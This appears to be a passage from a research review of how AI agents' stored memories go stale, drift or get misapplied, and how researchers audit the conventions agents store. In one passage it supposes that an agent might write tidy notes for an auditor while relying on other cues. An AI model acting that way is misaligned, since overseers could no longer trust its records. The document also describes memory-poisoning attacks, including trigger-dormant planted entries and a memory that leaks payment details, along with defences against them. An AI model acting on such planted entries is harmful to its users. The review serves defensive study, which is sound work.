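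AI agents may rely on outdated information even when the newer information is in the prompt. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about past conversations, along with every fact it needed. It got 36 wrong. Two models acting as judges agreed that it had used an old or incomplete version of the facts in 16 of these, only about 5 per cent of all the questions. Human annotators attributed errors to this problem less often than the judges did. Letting the model reason at length before answering did not help.

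The failure was much more common in scenarios that Fan and colleagues built to provoke it. With the whole conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a smaller Qwen model each gave the current answer only 15 per cent of the time. In some of these scenarios, one fact depended on another. For example, a team decides how many outside annotators to hire based on a project's size, which later changes. The agent may record the new size but still give the old number of annotators.

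Entries in a notebook can depend on each other in the same way. If a sender has written "A=red" and, further down, "small red square = AC", then changing only the first line to "D=red" leaves it with a current rule and an outdated example. Both experiments tested single agents. The same harm would occur between agents only if a partner changed how it uses a signal and the agent kept following its note despite the rounds that show the change.

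### Entries used where they do not belong

An accurate, current note can still do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MEMDRIFT, a benchmark of 105 professional tasks in which an agent chooses the settings for a software tool. The agent has five or six memories of its user's private life. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, which is no reason to choose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue.

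The experimenters measured the share of important settings that became worse than those the agent chose with no memories. When the memories showed a trait such as impatience or thrift, this share was between 0.38 and 0.83 across eight models. With neutral memories of similar length and style, it was between 0.05 and 0.12.

These are worst cases, because an automatic procedure revised each scenario over four attempts to find the version that affected GPT-5.2 most. The memories could also share words, such as "quick", with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues gave each task memories written for a different task, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85 per cent of the original effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41 per cent. Shared words therefore explain part of the result, and for GPT-5.4 perhaps most of it.

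The effect also persisted when three widely used memory programs stored and retrieved the memories. The programs often saved a preference as a general instruction without its context, so the agent could no longer tell that the preference concerned novels.

The equivalent for conventions would be an agent that learns a code with one partner and uses it with another. Suppose its notebook says "AC = small red square, with agent 3", and a later rewrite shortens this to "AC = small red square". The agent will then send AC to agent 5, which may use it for something else. Trying an old code on a new partner is often sensible, since the partner may share it and the agent has no better information, whereas the memories in MEMDRIFT were irrelevant by design. The harm would apply to conventions only if the agent kept using the old code after the new partner had shown that it uses another. MEMDRIFT could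 not test this because each trial was a single tool call with no feedback.

### Errors that agents copy from their own records

Many agents look up similar tasks they have done before and use them as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, a pattern they call experience-following. This helps when the stored answer is right, but the agent also tends to repeat wrong answers. If the program saves a repeated wrong answer, the agent has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task.

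The experiments tested three single agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the program added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
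| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every answer | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Answers that passed a check against the correct one | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving every answer was worse than saving none in two of the three tasks and made almost no difference in the third. To test whether errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving task, replacing the agent's own answers in the stored examples with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the program saved everything, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on, as one would expect if errors were building up.

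The strict check in the last row needs the correct answer, which agents in real use seldom have. Agents forming a convention sometimes have it, as in the signalling game. In LoopBench, by contrast, an agent might change its colour at the same time as a neighbour and see the conflict disappear. It might then record its own rule as a success and keep using it, even though the neighbour's move resolved the conflict and the rule had never worked.

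Deleting a bad entry may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions, the program records them, and the agent later infers the same rule from the record. The paper compares single agents that kept the rules they inferred with single agents that discarded each rule after using it for one task. Discarding was better in all four comparisons. The largest difference was for Llama 4 Scout on simulated household tasks, where it completed 54.7 per cent when it discarded its rules and 26.7 per cent when it kept them. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0 per cent of the same tasks when it discarded its rules and 92.7 per cent when it kept them.

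Keeping rules clearly hurt Llama's performance, but that does not establish a cycle in which faulty rules lead to more faulty rules, since an agent can do badly just by rereading one faulty rule. The direct evidence for the cycle is a correlation. In most of the settings examined, rules that an agent inferred from work done under a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves. A run of difficult tasks could make both rules look bad even if neither caused the other.

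An inferred rule is less risky when it is about a convention than when it is about a household task, as in these results, provided the partner can learn it. A rule about a household task is right or wrong whatever the agent believes, but a rule such as "A=red", which was an advantage in the signalling game's notebooks, becomes right if both agents follow it. The cycle could still prolong a disagreement, because after a sender deletes a line its partner does not share, the rounds it played under that line remain in its window, and it may write the same line again.

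### Meaning lost through rewriting

Repeated rewriting, the likely cause of convention drift in the signalling game, can also damage a single agent's notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write down general lessons. It still solved all 19 when it drew its lessons from all the puzzles at once, but when it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round.

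A model will probably do somewhat worse when retested on puzzles it has already solved, because some of its earlier successes were lucky. A larger test, with 33 puzzles and ten runs, allows a fairer comparison. GPT-5.4 solved 55.1 per cent after its first pass of updates and 38.5 per cent after its tenth. Lucky successes before the updates cannot explain this fall, because both scores were measured after the updates began.

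The lessons had three faults. The model grouped puzzles that only looked alike, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and, when the puzzles were too similar, wrote lessons that fitted only those puzzles. Newer models with full control over their notes also improved at first and then declined. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78 per cent without memory to a peak of 80, then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58 to 48, still above its 40 per cent without memory.

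Agents also lose information when a program summarises a long history to fit it into the prompt. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about ten software projects. With the original conversation in its prompt, it answered 90.1 per cent correctly. They then summarised the conversation to about a sixth of its length and added a long stretch of new work, and accuracy fell to 43.2 per cent. After two more such cycles it was 36.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for a model given none of the conversation. The new work may have caused part of the loss by distracting the model. Dennis and colleagues were also comparing summaries with their own method.

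In Dennis and colleagues' test of repeated summarizing, the first cycle did most of the damage, and most of what survived it also survived the next two. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) instead predicts that errors will grow faster and faster, because the mistakes in one summary feed into the next, and notes that the usual benchmarks do not measure this.

Real coding sessions suggest smaller losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 sessions, all given by users before a summary, and found that 81 per cent survived. Instructions about how to work disappeared about six times as often as instructions about what to build, which an agent can often recover from the files it has written. Conventions between agents are mostly about how to work. For example, if two agents forget their agreement on who calls back after a dropped connection,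 they cannot recover it from the finished product.

If each agent has a private memory, losses of this kind would mostly produce disagreement. Suppose two agents summarise their notes separately, and each has an 81 per cent chance of keeping a particular rule. Both keep it 66 per cent of the time and both lose it 4 per cent of the time. In almost a third of cases, one agent still follows the rule and the other has no record of it. Copies of the same model would probably tend to drop the same rules, so these mismatches would be less common. The risk is also small for a code that fits in a 150-word notebook and never needs a summary.

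Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, simulated this sort of decline in teams. Task success was 87.3 per cent in stable teams and 50.6 per cent in drifting ones, which also had almost six times as many conflicts between agents. The figures come from 847 artificial workflows that modelled how GPT-4 and Claude 3 agents might behave, and the simulation also supplied the labels for correct answers. The paper's discussion of its limitations refers to data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months, which makes the results sound like measurements, but they follow from Rath's assumptions and are not evidence about real teams.

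### Planted entries

Some bad entries come from outsiders. An agent that reads emails, web pages or documents may save part of what it reads, and in a later session it may treat that text as its own knowledge or its user's wishes. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 task sequences and found all five susceptible, though the effects varied widely.

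Each of those tests involved a single agent. With two agents, a planted entry could disrupt a convention if it misdescribed the partner's code and the agent trusted it over the partner's recent behaviour. The partner would see that its messages had stopped working but not why. If the agents used a shared store, the entry could reach all of them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites research in which harmful text spread more readily through shared memories than through separate ones.

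Keeping agents' memories separate offers limited protection against false claims if the agents still talk to each other. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which some agents promoted a made-up claim in messages and in articles on a simulated web. Every other agent kept a private summary of what it had learned, and published a supporting article if it accepted the claim. Up to 96 per cent of these agents accepted it.

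Acceptance barely declined after the promoters stopped. The committed minorities in the naming game stayed in the group throughout, but these promoters did not need to. The private summaries and the published articles both remained available, so this result alone does not show how much private memory contributed to the persistence.

The claims were false whatever the agents thought of them, but a false claim about a convention can become true if agents act on it. For example, if someone planted the statement that everyone in a group now uses M, it would become true if enough agents believed it and switched.

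### Two notebooks that disagree on one signal

Two agents can also make a small mismatch last by trying to repair it. In a hypothetical pair of coding agents, agent A writes files and marks them READY, and agent B handles them next. In A's notebook, READY means "written, needs checking", so A leaves the checking to B. In B's notebook, it means "checked, can be released". Either meaning would work if both agents used it.

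| Handover | READY in A's notebook | READY in B's notebook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs checking | Checked | B releases an unchecked file |
| 2 | Checked | Needs checking | Both agents check the same file |
| 3 | Needs checking | Checked | B releases an unchecked file |
| 4 onwards | Needs checking | Checked | B releases every unchecked file |

After the first failure, each agent works out what the other meant by READY and adopts that meaning. This would solve the problem if only one agent did it, but both do, so they swap meanings and fail again. The second repair swaps the meanings back, leaving the agents still mismatched.

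By the third failure, A and B have each recorded two changes to the meaning of READY, both of which went wrong. Each therefore adds "Do not change READY again" to its notebook. This is a reasonable lesson from an accurate record, but the agents now hold opposite meanings and neither will change. Later failures look to each agent like the other breaking the rule, and if it writes that down, it has another reason not to change.

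A repair works only if exactly one agent changes. If each changes with probability *q*, independently of the other, this happens with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If *q* is always one half, every repair has an even chance of working, and only about one pair in a thousand still disagrees after ten attempts. But if the notes make both agents more reluctant to change after each failure, so that *q* halves every time, the chance that a repair works falls from 50 per cent to 38, then 22, then 12. About 19 per cent of pairs then never agree.

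The halving is only an assumption, and better notes could help. An agent might record that both had changed at once and that one of them should not change next time, but if both then stay the same, they still disagree. Saving only successful handovers would not help either, because there are none to save. A single message asking what READY means would resolve the disagreement, if either agent realised that the word was the problem. No experiment described here has measured how often pairs get stuck like this. For it to happen, the agents must change at the same time, become less willing to change after failing, and not discuss the signal.

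### When both notebooks are wrong

A mistake in memory often does no harm if both agents make it. Suppose READY used to mean "checked" and both notebooks now define it as "needs checking". B checks every file, and the work goes as well as it did before. The new meaning is as much a convention in Lewis's sense as the old one, so a researcher who counted every departure from the original meaning as an error would exaggerate the harm.

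The reply is weaker when other people or agents rely on the signal, since a third agent that still uses the old meaning may release an unchecked file. The reply fails completely when the convention leaves out something the task needs. Suppose both notebooks come to contain only the entry "READY = can be released". A marks each file as soon as it is written, and B releases it immediately. Every handover succeeds and the work speeds up, but nobody checks the files, so if one in ten contains a fault, the pair releases all the faulty ones. When the agents still disagreed, duplicated checks and unexpected releases were at least signs that something was wrong.

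The same can happen in a group. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines false consensus as a state in which the share of agents that adopt an error passes a threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds. A test for a stable convention would be almost identical, because it would also check that most agents agree and keep agreeing. At the highest acceptance rate in Yu and colleagues' study, two agents picked at random would both have accepted the false claim about 92 per cent of the time, a level of agreement that would count as near-complete success in a naming game.

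When a task requires only agreement, such as choosing between Q and M, a high success rate is good evidence of a working convention. In most practical work, agents agree on a signal to get something else done, and researchers have to measure that result separately, for instance by counting the faults in the released files.

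## How stored conventions can be audited

If two agents release unchecked files and every handover still succeeds, their results give no one a reason to read their notebooks. A memory audit checks what the notes contain, who wrote them and when, whether they are still true, and whether they affect what the agents do. For a convention, the auditor also has to check whether the agents hold the same one.

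Researchers have studied such checks much less than ways to help agents remember. The June 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on persistent memory and related records, some under several headings. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored material and 200 with writing it, but only 88 with auditing, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback (restoring an earlier state). None reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required. The counts are estimates, and they probably understate the gap because the survey's searches deliberately favoured work on controlling memory. The share of works on auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12 per cent for 2023 to 46 per cent for 2026, so the gap is narrowing.

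The survey also lists six things to establish about any stored item: what authority it has over actions, who may use it, whether it can change, where it came from, whether anyone can undo its effects, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a command. The list omits whether a partner holds a matching record, which matters most for a convention.

### Auditing a two-agent code

Suppose two agents have played 200 rounds of the signalling game with 25 possible messages. The program has logged every target, message and guess, and saved both notebooks after each round. The auditor reads the meanings in each notebook, then works out the code in use by finding the message the sender used most often for each object. The table shows invented data for four of the eight objects.

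| Object | Sender's notebook | Receiver's notebook | Commonest message, rounds 101–150 | Commonest message, rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small red circle | AB | AB | AB (6 of 6) | AB (7 of 7) |
| Large red circle | AD | AD | AB (5 of 6) | AB (4 of 6) |
| Small red square | BE | AC | AC (7 of 7) | BE (5 of 6) |
| Large red square | AC | CE | CE (6 of 6) | AC (5 of 5) |

The small red circle is the only object for which both notebooks match the log. For the large red circle, the notebooks match each other, but the sender usually sends AB, which it also uses for the small red circle. An auditor who compared only the notebooks would miss this collision.

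The sender has reassigned AC from the small square to the large one, and its notebook is up to date. The receiver's notebook still describes the code from before round 151. The saved versions can help explain the change. If the sender's new line appeared in round 155 and it first sent AC for the large square in round 158, the note could have caused the change. If the sender used AC this way before writing the line, the note only recorded the change.

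Each object is the target only about six times in 50 rounds. If a sender uses AB for an object 60 per cent of the time and AD otherwise, there is an 18 per cent chance that AD will appear more often than AB in six rounds, and a 28 per cent chance that the two will tie. Longer blocks give more reliable counts but can hide a recent change.

The auditor should also check how the receiver interprets each message. Talebirad and colleagues found that, across runs, the information messages carried about the target correlated closely (0.87) with the information they carried about the receiver's guess. But a receiver that always confused the same two objects would do equally well on this measure, so the auditor has to look at individual messages. For the message AC, the most useful rounds are those in which both red squares were candidates. Only about two of its last five uses would qualify.

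A code that gives the target's rank among the four candidates would mislead the auditor. It needs only four messages, so at least five of the eight objects would appear to share a message with another object. If a pair scores better than a perfect reader of the reconstructed code could, the auditor has probably misunderstood how the code works.

The last step is to alter an entry and replay a round. To test the sender's line for the large red circle, the auditor restores the sender's prompt from a round with that target and calls the model 20 times, because it can give different answers to the same prompt. They then change AD in the notebook to an unused message, such as DE, and call it 20 more times. If the sender switches to DE, it is following the line. If it keeps sending AB, it is following something else, probably the recent rounds in its context window.

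A stronger test would replace AB with an unused message in both notebooks and clear both context windows. If the pair still succeeded with the small red circle, the notes alone could sustain that part of the convention. Clearing the windows without changing the message would be less informative, because two copies of one model might both favour AB even without the notes.

Talebirad and colleagues reconstructed codes from logs and read the senders' notebooks but did not alter entries and replay. Doing so for every object in both notebooks would take 8 × 2 × 40 = 640 model calls, compared with 400 for the whole game.

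### Recording where a note came from

An auditor can do much of this faster if the program records each note's history. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends storing every memory with its source type, time, author, supporting evidence and later changes, along with how the agent transformed the evidence and how confident it was. The receiver's line "AC = small red square" would then list its supporting rounds, and an auditor could see that none came after round 150.

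A record of who wrote an entry can mislead because it does not show where the content came from. An agent may read an attacker's web page, summarise it and save the summary with a valid digital signature of its own. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore links each entry to the earlier entries that influenced it. If a strong chain of links leads back to an untrusted source, the program does not take sensitive actions based on that entry.

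The main tests used scripted attacks and no real language model. Signatures stopped one of three kinds of attack, and signatures with links stopped all three. In a smaller test with a real model deliberately set up to be vulnerable, all six attacks succeeded against signatures alone and none succeeded against the full system.

Each link depends on an estimate of how much one entry influenced another. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the estimate was 0.9 for the first link and fell by 30 per cent with each further one, reaching 0.22 at the fifth. A program that ignored links below 0.3 could not trace the chain past the fourth. An agent that rewrites its notebook every round could create a chain of 200 links. A program could follow unchanged lines by matching their text, but it would still have to estimate the links between reworded ones. Separate entries are easier to trace because they stay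 the same until the agent edits them.

Saved versions let an auditor undo a change as well as find it. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) saved an agent's whole memory after every write. They showed the agent a full conversation, restored its memory to an earlier point, and asked questions that it should answer as if the later part had never happened. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores, where 100 means every answer fully matched the correct one.

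| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later events, leaving its memory unchanged | 2.3 |
| Do the same with the full history in the prompt | 19.3 |
| Retrieve relevant passages without restoring the memory | 28.9 |
| Restore the earlier memory | 36.1 |

Restoring the memory worked best, but when given a description such as "before the Paris trip", the system picked the correct version only 20.5 per cent of the time on these conversations. An auditor who could look up versions by round number would not need this search.

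To restore a convention, an auditor has to restore both agents' notebooks and windows. If the auditor takes only the sender's notebook back to round 150 after the receiver has learned the new code, the two agents will disagree again. Windows that aren't restored will still show the later rounds. Su and colleagues' system also deletes all later versions after a rollback, so an auditor should copy them first to keep the evidence of what went wrong.

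### Fixed records and locked entries

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a framework called SSGM, which has not been tested experimentally. SSGM keeps a permanent record of raw events beside the notes an agent can edit, and periodically corrects the notes against that record. It also rejects new notes that contradict a protected set of core facts, and hides notes that are out of date or that the agent has no permission to read.

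Lam and colleagues argue mathematically that regular corrections limit how much error builds up in the notes. If each update adds an error of at most *ε*, the total could reach *Tε* after *T* updates. If the program corrects the notes every *N* updates, the error that builds up between corrections is at most *Nε*. Over 200 updates with a correction every 20, the limit falls from 200*ε* to 20*ε*, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. The argument assumes that each correction brings the notes back close to the truth however long the agent has been running, which is hard to achieve.

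Their measure of error is also a poor fit for codes. It compares numerical representations of the overall meaning of two texts. "AC = small red square" and "AC = large red square" would probably score as very similar, but swapping one for the other can make a round fail.

When the notes store a convention, the auditor also has to decide which period of the permanent record to correct them against. In the illustration, if the small red square was AC for 150 rounds and then BE for 50, a correction based on the whole record would bring back AC. That would help if the receiver still used AC, but do harm if both agents had switched to BE.

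Talebirad and colleagues also make a simpler proposal, which is to treat established meanings as fixed. This has not been tested and could preserve early mistakes. If a sender chose each object's first message at random from 25 and the program locked it immediately, there would be a 71 per cent chance that at least two objects permanently shared a message. Lam and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own design, where a program that rejects contradictions might fail to record that a user has moved house.

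It would be safer to lock an entry only after checking that both notebooks and the log agree on it and that no other object uses the same message. Waiting for a run of successes would not solve the problem, since a pair can succeed often with a code that has collisions.

A narrower lock might stop most of the damage from drift while still allowing repairs. The program could forbid the sender to move a message from one object to another, but let it give an object a message that has never meant anything else. In the illustration, this would stop AC from moving to the large square but still let the large circle change from AB to AD. Each change uses up a message, so the lock would suit a game with 25 messages better than one with eight. This lock is untested. The closest evidence comes from Anand and colleagues' game, where telling the sender to keep its rule did not help when the receiver had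 not yet learned it.

### Changing a memory and replaying

Researchers have tested replay on single agents whose memories contained planted entries. The simplest version, in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), runs the same request with and without memory, and attributes harmful behaviour to memory only if it disappears when the memory is removed. This test does not identify which entry caused the behaviour.

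In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) traced successful attacks to the stored memories responsible. They removed each retrieved memory in turn, replayed the request and measured how much the harm fell. They combined this with a score for how strongly each memory contradicted similar ones, then deleted the most suspicious memories. With GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of attacks on a question-answering agent from 70 per cent to zero. When the same number of memories was deleted at random, the rate was 74 per cent. In a second task, the audit cut the rate from 83.3 per cent to zero. These before-and-after figures are close to the measure of recovery that *Always-On Agents* found to be missing.

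An auditor who removes one memory at a time can miss the effect of entries that support each other. If a sender's notebook contains both "A=red, C=square" and "small red square = AC", deleting either line may not change the sender's behavior because the other is still there. The auditor would have to change both together.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a faster method in *DriftGuard*. They use "memory drift" to mean a harmful memory diverting an agent, not convention drift. Their program restores the agent's state just before an action, and a language model rewrites one memory to remove any suspicious instruction and keep the useful content. The agent continues from that point once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. The program records whether the next action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.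 It repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result.

Replaying every memory while an agent is working is too slow, so Pan and colleagues trained a small model on the replay results to predict which memories would cause trouble. Another model rewrote those memories before the agent used them. They compared this method with a language model that judged memories by reading them. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded on one of their three benchmarks.

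| Type of planted memory | No defence | Model that reads the memories | DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 46.7 | 18.3 | 5.3 |
| Forged record of past work | 48.3 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Dormant until a trigger appears | 77.4 | 13.9 | 3.3 |

DriftGuard also added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 8.5 seconds for the model that read the memories. Direct replay took about 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

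An example from Pan and colleagues shows how reading stored memories can mislead an auditor. An agent booking a flight retrieved five memories. One looked suspicious but was harmless, while another looked routine but caused the agent to send the payment details to an attacker. Only rewriting the routine-looking memory stopped the theft.

Replay shows whether a note has an effect, but not whether the note is right. In the illustration, altering the receiver's line for AC might well change its guesses even though the line is out of date, so an auditor of a convention also needs the log. DriftGuard would also need new training for its predictions, because Pan and colleagues tested tool-using agents under attack, not pairs of agents sharing a code.

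### What an audit can miss

A clear, accurate note can still have no effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the memories of agents using 13 models in nine environments. Replacing detailed records of past work with irrelevant ones usually made the agents do worse. Corrupting summaries of lessons learned, or replacing them with meaningless symbols, made little difference. The pattern was the same in a system with several agents.

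In one system that stored only summaries, removing the summaries lowered performance on all four web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text had little effect. Having some text there seems to have mattered more than its content. An auditor should therefore test an entry by changing its meaning, not just by deleting it, because deletion could make an entry look influential even if its content has no effect.

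Zhao and colleagues think that vague summaries are part of the reason. By round 30, the summary notes in the signalling game had become fixed reminders, such as to reuse confirmed meanings, and they would probably have just as little influence. A line such as "AC = small red square" is much more specific, as are some of the strategy notes in LoopBench. These may have more influence, but nobody has tested this by altering them.

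A code can also be hard to read even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Most of Talebirad and colleagues' pairs used arbitrary strings, though they had no reason to keep them secret. An auditor could decode the strings only because the program had logged the target of every message. Two coding agents that developed a shorthand would leave no such log, so an auditor would have to infer the meanings from what the agents did next.

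Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, offer a measure that needs only the messages. It estimates how much a message reduces the uncertainty about what comes next, given what came before it:

*ε_A* = 1 − *H*(next | previous, message) / *H*(next | previous)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value ranges from 0, when the message does not help predict what comes next, to 1, when it makes what comes next fully predictable. Hafez and colleagues calculated it for 58 conversations between a person and a model and for eight between models. When they swapped messages with others from the same conversation, the value typically fell by about 90 per cent, so it depends on which reply followed which message. They have not tested whether the measure detects faults, and it does not show cause and effect. A receiver that always misunderstood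 AC in the same way would also get a high value, so the measure could at most help an auditor decide where to look.

Models can also act on reasoning they do not write down. In the game with the cat and dog, copies of Gemini shared a code for the light without any stored note, so an auditor who read only their memories would have found no convention. The sender in the signalling game gave a reason of up to 20 words for each message, but this may not have been why it chose the message. An auditor can find an unwritten regularity in logs and learn from replays what changes it, but cannot establish the model's reasons from either.

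### The costs of checking

Automatic checks still leave a lot for people to review. On Pan and colleagues' hardest benchmark, replay had marked about 4 per cent of one agent's memories as problems. DriftGuard found 55 per cent of these at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless memories. Out of 1,000 memories, it would flag about 23 real problems and 96 harmless entries, so about four-fifths of the entries a reviewer checked would be false alarms. None of these studies measured how long human review takes. If two agents each saved 200 versions of a 150-word notebook, a reviewer could have 60,000 words to read.

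Agents might also write their private notes differently if they know an auditor will read them. An agent might write a tidy list for the auditor while relying on its window to choose messages, or leave out doubts that would help it later. No one has tested the methods here for this effect. An experimenter could tell half of the pairs that someone will read their notebooks, then compare the two halves on accuracy and on how closely their notes match what they do.

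Reporting the results to the agents is a larger intervention. If an auditor told both agents in the earlier example that their definitions of READY differed, each might adopt the other's meaning, and they would still disagree. The auditor would have to tell them which meaning to keep. This would resolve the disagreement, but a researcher could no longer count the result as a convention the agents had formed by themselves.
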